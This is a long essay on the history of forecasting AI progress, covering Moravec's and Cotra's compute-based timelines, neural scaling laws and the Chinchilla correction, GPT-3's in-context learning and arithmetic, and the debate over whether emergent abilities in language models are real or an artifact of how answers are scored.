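Vinge's waking network is a good example of what Yudkowsky criticized in *The Futility of Emergence*. He argued that people who call intelligence emergent can't name any outcome this rules out, so they know no more than they did before. He suggested removing the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether its meaning changes. He accepted "X emerges from Y" when Y is a detailed model, such as chemistry arising from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

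This defeats bare appeals to emergence, but not Moravec's forecast, which can be stated without that word. His forecast would have been wrong if $1,000 computers had stalled at a billion instructions per second.

Moravec's measured trend covered only the price of computing. To extend it to human abilities, he relied on his comparison of computers with the brain and on a short list of programs that had improved as computers got faster. That evidence is thin, but the forecast was testable. It would have failed if researchers had had cheap, brain-speed computers for decades and their programs were still no better at vision and reading than those of 1998.

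In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky raised a different objection, which does apply to Moravec. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Matching the brain on one property guarantees nothing if engineers use that property in a completely different way. This is a strong argument against treating 10¹⁴ as a threshold. It is weaker against the view that computing power drives progress, because programs had improved with more computing but not with more electricity alone.

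Yudkowsky's 2007 test is also a limited guide to accuracy. Markram's forecast would pass because he had a detailed model, but it was still wrong.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. By Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a human brain would take about 32 years to perform that many. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs, but it could not do most people's jobs.

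In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which would mean raising world economic growth from about 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck, which makes it a descendant of Moravec's.

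Her main formula was

training operations = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵, and she raised it to 10¹⁶ because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience is needed to determine whether a change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of horizons needed in training. She took it from a scaling law, and it grows with the number of parameters.

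Suppose N is 10¹⁵. If one second of experience is enough to judge a change, as it might be for predicting the next word, training takes 10³¹ operations. If judging a change takes a year, as it might for running a company, training takes about 3 × 10³⁸. These are close to the ends of Cotra's range, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Three of Cotra's six "anchors" used short, medium and long horizons. The other three were based on a human lifetime of learning, the amount of information in the genome, and all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution. She assigned each anchor a probability, then compared the result with forecasts of computer prices, spending and algorithmic progress (improvements that let researchers reach the same performance with less computation). According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), she put the chance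 of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Cotra soon moved these dates earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought short-horizon training more likely to be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

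*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that the original report's biggest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra's forecasts of spending and computer prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the later estimate was 3 times. Combined with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. At the faster rate, a trillion-fold increase takes about 12 years instead of 22.

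Her evidence on algorithms came mainly from one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching the 2012 image-recognition network took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not directly optimise a kind of model nobody had trained. She acknowledged spending the least time on this part of the model. A blogger called Nostalgebraist had criticised this weakness, saying she had "spent time on the wrong things".

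David Schneider-Joseph also criticized the brain comparisons, in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. He observed that Cotra had judged how far algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, though algorithms changed enormously in that time.

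As of late 2026, Cotra's median forecast of 2052 looks too late. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year. It reports that AI systems have already constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. When John Crox put updated growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, it gave a median of 2030. However, the world economy is growing by far less than 20 per cent a year, so the forecast has not yet failed by Cotra's strict definition.

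Holden Karnofsky defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The report's argument that transformative AI was likely this century still looks sound. The report was less useful for judging how soon AI might arrive, since it gave only a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2031, and Alexander now describes serious forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

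### Why the dates did better than the mechanisms

If effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves the forecast date by less than four years. This is partly why Moravec and Cotra could use such crude comparisons without ruining their forecasts. Alexander notes that keeping only Cotra's most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes her result. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds every year.

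Faster computers also helped almost every method, so a forecaster could get the date roughly right without knowing which method would succeed. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn from brain scans, but they built language models by training them on text. Moravec put social interaction among the last human skills that machines would master, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination, but machines could converse fluently without having mastered the other two.

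Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last ten years. At those rates, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 58 in a decade, and training computation by about a million. Much of the difference came from companies spending more, which they could justify because they can copy a trained model for millions of users. Moravec had noticed that robots' learning could also be copied, but he expected human-like machines to arrive only once hardware was cheap.

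Luck may explain the rest. The writer Charles Platt observed that AI forecasters tend to put success about thirty years away, and Alexander's 2022 essay considers whether Cotra's median was another example. Vinge said thirty years in 1993, Kurzweil's date was thirty years after his book, and Cotra's was 32 years after her report. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, this habit alone would have made forecasts from about 2000 accurate and forecasts from 2020 about twenty years too late. Armstrong and colleagues also found that dated forecasts of AI are widely scattered, so some were bound to land near the right year.

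Moravec fits this pattern less well. From 1988 to 2004 he kept the date for a cheap brain-speed computer at about 2030, whereas Platt's rule would have made it 16 years later. This was partly luck, because he raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold in that time and a faster fall in prices happened to offset the change. But he could point to a price trend that then continued for decades.

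Kurzweil has a weaker claim to forecasting skill. The computer he forecast for 2019 turned out more than a thousand times slower than he predicted, and progress came from methods other than the brain scanning he expected. If a machine does pass his test by 2029, his forecast will have been correct, but not for the reasons he gave.

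## Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2017–2021

Moravec could show that computing was getting cheaper, but he had to guess how more of it would affect a program's abilities. From 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu and then at OpenAI measured part of that relationship. Their scaling laws expressed the argument from scale as a formula that anyone with enough hardware could test.

### Power laws in four kinds of task

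Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, next-word prediction, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they trained networks on portions of a large dataset, roughly doubling the portion each time, and searched for the network size that did best on each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

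Once a network had enough data to learn anything, its error fell as a power of the number of training examples, *m*:

error = α × m^β

Here α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. Existing theory mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. The measured values were about −0.31 for images, −0.30 for speech, −0.13 for translation and −0.066 for predicting words. Halving the error takes about nine times as much data when β is −0.31 and about 36,000 times as much when β is −0.066.

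Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the error, but they found nothing that changed the exponent β. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same β. They expected the error to stop falling eventually, because some errors would remain however much data a network had, but none of their real tasks had reached that floor. Michele Banko and Eric Brill had seen a similar curve in a single language task in 2001, but nobody had shown that the pattern was so general.

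### Ten times the compute, 11 per cent less loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues focused on language in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They mostly used transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Changing the depth and width of the networks hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

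The amount of computing mattered much more. When they divided it as well as possible between a larger model and more text, the loss followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent. A thousand times the compute lowers it by about 29 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times. The formula fitted over a hundred-millionfold range of compute. A similar formula for the number of parameters had an exponent of 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent.

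These returns are poor, but they were regular enough for a laboratory to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their law for compute should fail. Their formulas recommended using most extra compute for larger models and increasing the training text only slowly, so the law would eventually predict a lower loss than that amount of text allowed. They put this point at a trillion parameters and 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. They had no theory of why their scaling laws held and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

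OpenAI tested the law by training GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. The verdict on the law's prediction of loss is "right and on time".

### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to use additional compute. They had recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute train a model about five times as large on only twice as much text, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Two years later, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They tested this rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same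 compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By the new rule, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from training runs that had not finished. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of it to leaving some parameters out of the count, which matters most in small models.

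The correction kept the idea that loss falls smoothly and predictably, and it mostly removed the predicted breakdown, which had depended on the assumption that training text would grow slowly with compute. If text grows with the square root of compute, the 2020 law for data gives an exponent of 0.5 × 0.095, or about 0.048, almost the same as the law for compute. But the original error had misled anyone who treated the parameter count as the measure of progress. Laboratories now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

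### In-context learning

Before GPT-3, researchers usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the text the model had to continue. For example, a prompt might show several words with punctuation between the letters, each followed by the clean word, and then end with "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =". The model should continue with "succession". The model's parameters do not change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. This is called in-context learning, and nobody had designed GPT-3 to do it.

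GPT-3 solved 8 per cent of these puzzles with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only 27 per cent with a hundred. On many tasks, larger models benefited more from examples. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks from its training, and suspected that the answer varied by task.

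OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown a weak form of in-context learning in 2019, answering 4 per cent of the questions in one test. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that this ability would improve with scale, as loss did, and they trained GPT-3 partly to find out. They had no scaling curve for the ability itself, so they could not predict how much it would improve.

### Arithmetic and the missing step

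The table gives the scores of eight OpenAI models on two kinds of arithmetic. OpenAI trained all eight on the same number of tokens, and each prompt contained 50 worked examples.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2% | 1% |
| 350 million | 4% | 3% |
| 760 million | 4% | 3% |
| 1.3 billion | 5% | 3% |
| 2.7 billion | 9% | 4% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | 6% |
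| 13 billion | 56% | 7% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 29% |

By the 2020 formula for model size, loss should fall by about 26 per cent between the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters. Over that range, addition improved by 10 percentage points. The step to 13 billion parameters should lower the loss by only another 5 per cent, but addition improved by 44 points. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the two steps. (Researchers later disputed whether such jumps were real or came from the way they scored the answers.)

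Performance on other tasks changed with size in different ways across the same eight models. Scores on trivia questions rose fairly steadily, from 7 per cent to 71. On a hard test of whether one sentence implies another, every model except the largest scored close to chance. All eight, including GPT-3, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time at reversing the letters of a word. No one could have predicted these differences from the models' losses alone.

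Even a single model's score varied with the number of examples in its prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15 per cent of two-digit additions right with no examples, 73 per cent with one and 56 per cent with fifty, although its loss was the same each time.

Kaplan and colleagues borrowed Anderson's phrase "more is different" to warn that smooth improvements in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models could do. GPT-3's performance on arithmetic bore this out within months. But they had not said which abilities would change, so nobody could use the warning to prepare.

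GPT-3 probably did more than recite memorised sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, while the model got 80 per cent right. It also made mistakes that suggest calculation, such as failing to carry a 1. But it was not using a general method, since its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent with four digits and 10 per cent with five. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models do better on numbers that are common in their training text, and attributes this partly to the way models divide large numbers into unpredictable chunks.

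If arithmetic is hard for a model partly because of how numbers are split into chunks, a small model should improve when they are split differently. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reported that GPT-2, which is much smaller than GPT-3, learned addition and subtraction when fine-tuned on numbers split into digits. Without the splitting, it did very badly on four- and five-digit numbers. GPT-3 did worse when the numbers were split only in the prompt, without fine-tuning. So a model's size was not the only obstacle to arithmetic, and a threshold measured in parameters would have applied only to one way of writing numbers.

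### Sutton's lesson and Gwern's hypothesis

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, had already drawn a broad lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, general methods that used more computation eventually outperformed researchers' attempts to build in human knowledge of the subject. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation and advised researchers to build in only methods that let a machine discover things for itself.

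Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week. He objected that people had only moved to another part of the process. They designed image-recognition networks to recognize an object wherever it appeared in a picture, and they labelled the pictures. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

Sutton's claim counts as a specified appeal because he cited a measured trend, but it is a loose one because he gave no date and named no particular ability. Language models have since become its most popular example, though Sutton has reservations about using them as one. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that these models also absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge, and he said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

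Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written just after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, set out a bolder "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. To lower its loss, a model first learns letter frequencies, which help with every word, then spelling, then grammar, and further gains depend on rarer and harder cases. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that cannot choose between "he" and "she" wastes one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Branwen concluded that a tiny improvement in average loss may therefore reflect an important gain in understanding, and that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to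 reason about it as well as they do.

This argument proposes a mechanism, though Gwern acknowledged that the necessary text might not exist, or that a model might use all its capacity to memorise facts. The argument describes what a perfect predictor would need but doesn't show that training will find it. Ray's claim about machine code has the same gap.

Several of the essay's forecasts can be checked:

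- A model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its later models, so outsiders cannot score this.
- Many benchmarks would fall by 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 scored 78 per cent, GPT-4 scored 87.5 in 2023, and people score about 94. The direction was right, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size.
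- GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. This was wrong, and a note added in 2025 concedes it.

In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Hage reports another of Gwern's estimates, that human-level performance would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, and puts the cost at around $10 trillion. The estimate assumes that models must halve their error to match people, which takes about a million times the compute or somewhat more when the scaling exponent is near 0.05. It doesn't account for better algorithms. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it will grow by a factor of 2.2 million in little more than six years. Models can also match people at many tasks before they predict every kind of text as well as people do, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

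### What scale was not supposed to fix

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of trained networks, including their need for large amounts of data, weakness at open-ended inference and unreliability. He thought researchers would have to supplement networks with other techniques to reach general intelligence. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed hybrids of networks and symbolic reasoning. That year he tested GPT-2 on simple puzzles. When he gave it a story in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the new total as seventeen. When GPT-3 came out, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found new failures. In one, they used a story in which a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and in GPT-3's continuation the person was dead.

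Some critics made more specific claims about what language models could never do. In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" and judged that completing the sum was beyond it and any other pure language model. By the time the paper appeared in July, GPT-3 was adding two-digit numbers perfectly. Their claim about meaning is harder to assess because people disagree about what would count as learning meaning.

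On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68 per cent to 86, though much of the gain came from including examples that showed the answer should be exactly one word. With such examples, even a model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78 per cent, beating the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. Bisk and colleagues had mistaken a problem with how the task was presented for a limit on what larger models could do.

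In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger Nostalgebraist predicted that loss would keep falling but denied that larger models would be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". "Smart" is too vague to score. The forecast about reasoning was wrong as a forecast about language models, since by 2025 they were solving problems at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But those models had also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so Nostalgebraist could fairly reply that size alone did not produce this ability.

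The same question arises for most of the failures that critics named.

| Failure | Did later models repair it? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Losing count of the frogs | Yes, from GPT-3 onwards | Mostly more parameters and text |
| Last words in LAMBADA | Yes, GPT-3 | Scale and better prompts |
| Everyday physical sense, such as harmless juice | Largely, by GPT-4 in 2023 | Scale, and training on human instructions and preferences |
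| Adding long numbers | Largely, from about 2022 | Writing out the steps, or calling a calculator |
| Abstract reasoning | Largely, from 2024 | Reinforcement learning and long written reasoning |
| Needing far more text than a person | No | – |
| Stating falsehoods with confidence | Partly | Better training and access to search |

Marcus was wrong about several of his examples but has a reasonable case on the general point, because a language model that calls a calculator or a proof checker is a kind of hybrid, though a looser one than he proposed. He was also right about data and reliability. His weakest inference was that a particular mistake showed a permanent limit, since the next model often got the same question right.

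### Who saw it coming

Brown and colleagues deserve more credit as forecasters than they usually get. They had just shown how much scale could do, but they wrote that scaling up pure prediction was likely to run into limits. They suggested having models learn goals from people, fine-tuning them with reinforcement learning and adding images. OpenAI and its competitors later did all three.

The researchers who had fitted the curve predicted GPT-3's loss numerically, and the same laboratory predicted its in-context learning in general terms. No one appears to have forecast its arithmetic scores or the model size at which they would rise. Gwern asked whether anybody had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of." Gwern also admitted having expected returns to be flattening by 100 billion parameters. Gwern's essay explained why GPT-3 worked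 after the fact, so only its claims about later models were predictions.

Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI clearly believed in scale earlier, since they spent millions of dollars on it, but the spending doesn't show which abilities they expected. The connectionists of the 1980s have a weaker claim to having predicted the results, because they never gave a network size.

Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that many researchers first saw the GPT-3 paper as disappointing and wasteful, then said within half a year that they had predicted it all along. This is the impression of one partisan observer. In the same essay, Gwern forecast that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out about six months later, and its rivals soon followed. Gwern left the forecast in place and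 added a note calling it the most important wrong prediction in the essay.

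## The dispute over sudden abilities in language models, 2022–2024

GPT-3's addition scores jumped between two model sizes while the loss fell smoothly. In 2022 researchers began collecting similar cases, and a year later they were arguing about whether the jumps were real. If abilities appear without warning, a laboratory can predict a model's loss and still have little idea what the model will be able to do. But a different scoring method might make the jumps foreseeable if they come from how researchers score the answers.

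### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, described abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. Several of the group had helped to fit the scaling laws and train GPT-3. In three-digit addition, OpenAI's models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and GPT-3 got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 per cent.

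Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to a season's average weather and a single ability to the weather on one day. The average is easier to predict because it covers so many cases. Suppose one token in a million is part of the answer to a three-digit addition problem, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The model has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only about 0.000005, which nobody would notice.

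They also pointed out that a model can have an ability for some time before anyone finds it. Such a discovery can be a surprise whatever the shape of the scaling curve. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players discovered that with the right prompts it would discuss any topic.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) argued that predictable loss would encourage companies to build larger models by making the investment less risky, while unpredictable abilities would make the consequences hard to anticipate. An ability that appears only at large scale might be harmful.

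### Steinhardt's advice to forecasters

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending measured trends, and Steinhardt argued that breaks in trends are themselves a trend. He listed four breaks. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and faster computers did the same for deep networks around 2015. GPT-3 showed strong in-context learning in 2020. In 2021 researchers reported "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, after perhaps a hundred times as much training, starts to get new examples right. Steinhardt concluded from these dates that breaks would become more frequent.

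Four cases are weak evidence of a trend, especially since recent ones are easier to recall. The first two were also gradual changes in what researchers had the resources to do, rather than sudden changes in one network. Steinhardt acknowledged that the list was probably biased but still offered to bet on further breaks. He did not define a break, so the forecast is too vague to score.

Jacob Steinhardt advised researchers to rely less on data alone when making predictions. He thought they typically used 95 per cent empiricism and 5 per cent philosophy, meaning arguments and thought experiments, and he recommended something closer to half and half. (He put himself at 70 to 30.) A reader objected that he had given no evidence that philosophy predicts sudden changes any better. He replied that he was not claiming it was superior, which is fair, but leaves open why a forecaster should adopt the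 new proportions. The overview of his essay series, *More Is Different for AI*, also says that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. He had also organised a contest with dated forecasts of benchmark scores, which provides a firmer test.

### The 2022 definition and the count of 137

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition used in most of the dispute: an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

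"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected published results from OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers around the world. The table gives some of the scales at which an ability first appeared. The last two rows concern methods and give the scale at which each method began to help.

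| Ability or method | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
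| Writing out steps before answering a maths problem | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on written-out steps, for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The largest figure for compute is about 28,000 times the smallest, so there was no single scale at which models became capable.

Word in Context, a test of word meanings, shows how easily people mistake a lack of scale for some other shortcoming. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because the model reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, yet it beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues' suspicion was wrong, though they had offered it only as a possibility.

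More scale was not always necessary for a new ability to appear. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought PaLM's training text and design might explain the difference, and they stressed that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022) lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from separate papers and 12 methods that work only in large enough models. The total depends heavily on how one divides abilities, since the 51 exam subjects could equally count as one. The evidence for some entries is also thin. Twenty-five of the BIG-Bench abilities appeared only in the largest PaLM model. PaLM came in just three sizes, each about eight times the last, so the apparent leap on those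 tasks is one high score after two low ones.

Wei expected further scaling to produce more abilities. The 2022 paper had named tasks that models could not yet do as the most likely candidates, including dozens in BIG-Bench, and mentioned chess and difficult mathematics. Later models mastered difficult mathematics, but with extensive reinforcement learning as well as scale. The general forecast is too vague to score because it gave no date or size.

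Wei and colleagues were also wrong to infer that, because emergent abilities are absent in small models and present in large ones, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the small ones. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. A coach who measured the height of each jump could predict this change, even though it would surprise a coach who recorded only successes.

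### How exact marking produces a leap

Three researchers at Stanford argued that many of the published leaps arise in this way. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a smooth scaling law. Suppose the average loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of the number of parameters, *N*:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, that probability is

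p = e^(−loss)

It rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has n tokens and the marker accepts only a perfect answer, a rule called exact match. Every token has to be right. If each is right with probability p, whatever happens with the others, then the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself n times:

exact-match score ≈ pⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results.

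| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three wrong tokens and adds about 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one and adds about 56.

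The same thing happens when the loss follows a scaling law. If the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, multiplying the parameters by some fixed factor always halves the loss. Each halving changes the exact-match score to its square root, so if the first model scored 0.1 per cent, the next four would score about 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent. A researcher who had seen only the first two models might well conclude that they lacked the ability, although the loss had been falling at a steady rate.

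Small tests make the change look even sharper, because a low success rate can show up as a score of zero. A model with a p of 0.5 gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

The formula is only approximate because a model's errors are not independent. A missed carry in one column, for example, can affect the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this, but they needed only the general shape of the curve, which resembles the published curves.

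Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 and then 0.51 scores 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves smoothly from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. This explains a leap on one question, but the average over a whole exam would leap only if many questions crossed the halfway mark at about the same model size, which the argument gives no reason to expect.

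### Re-marking the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by asking the four GPT-3 models then available to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked the longer answers right or wrong, scores rose sharply at the largest model size. When they marked the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved steadily with size. They then returned to right-or-wrong marking but used many more questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance.

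This is good evidence, because the models' answers were the same and only the marking differed. But the four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the sudden improvement at addition in the original GPT-3 results began between 6.7 billion and 13 billion. With no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion, the experiment could not have detected a sudden change in that range.

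For BIG-Bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. The cases came from only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and more than 92 per cent used either exact match or the all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. Those two metrics are standard ways to mark a test, so they would account for a large share of the cases even if metrics had nothing to do with leaps. The 92 per cent figure therefore needs comparing with the two metrics' share of all BIG-Bench tasks.

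A second test on BIG-Bench avoids that problem. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a leap and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, and the leaps disappeared. They also warned that some leaps would probably appear by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 possible combinations (the paper's figure is about a million).

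Finally, they produced leaps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities, by training small networks and scoring them with harsh metrics. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply at a certain size. Another set learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but there was a leap when a network had to classify several in a row correctly to get any credit.

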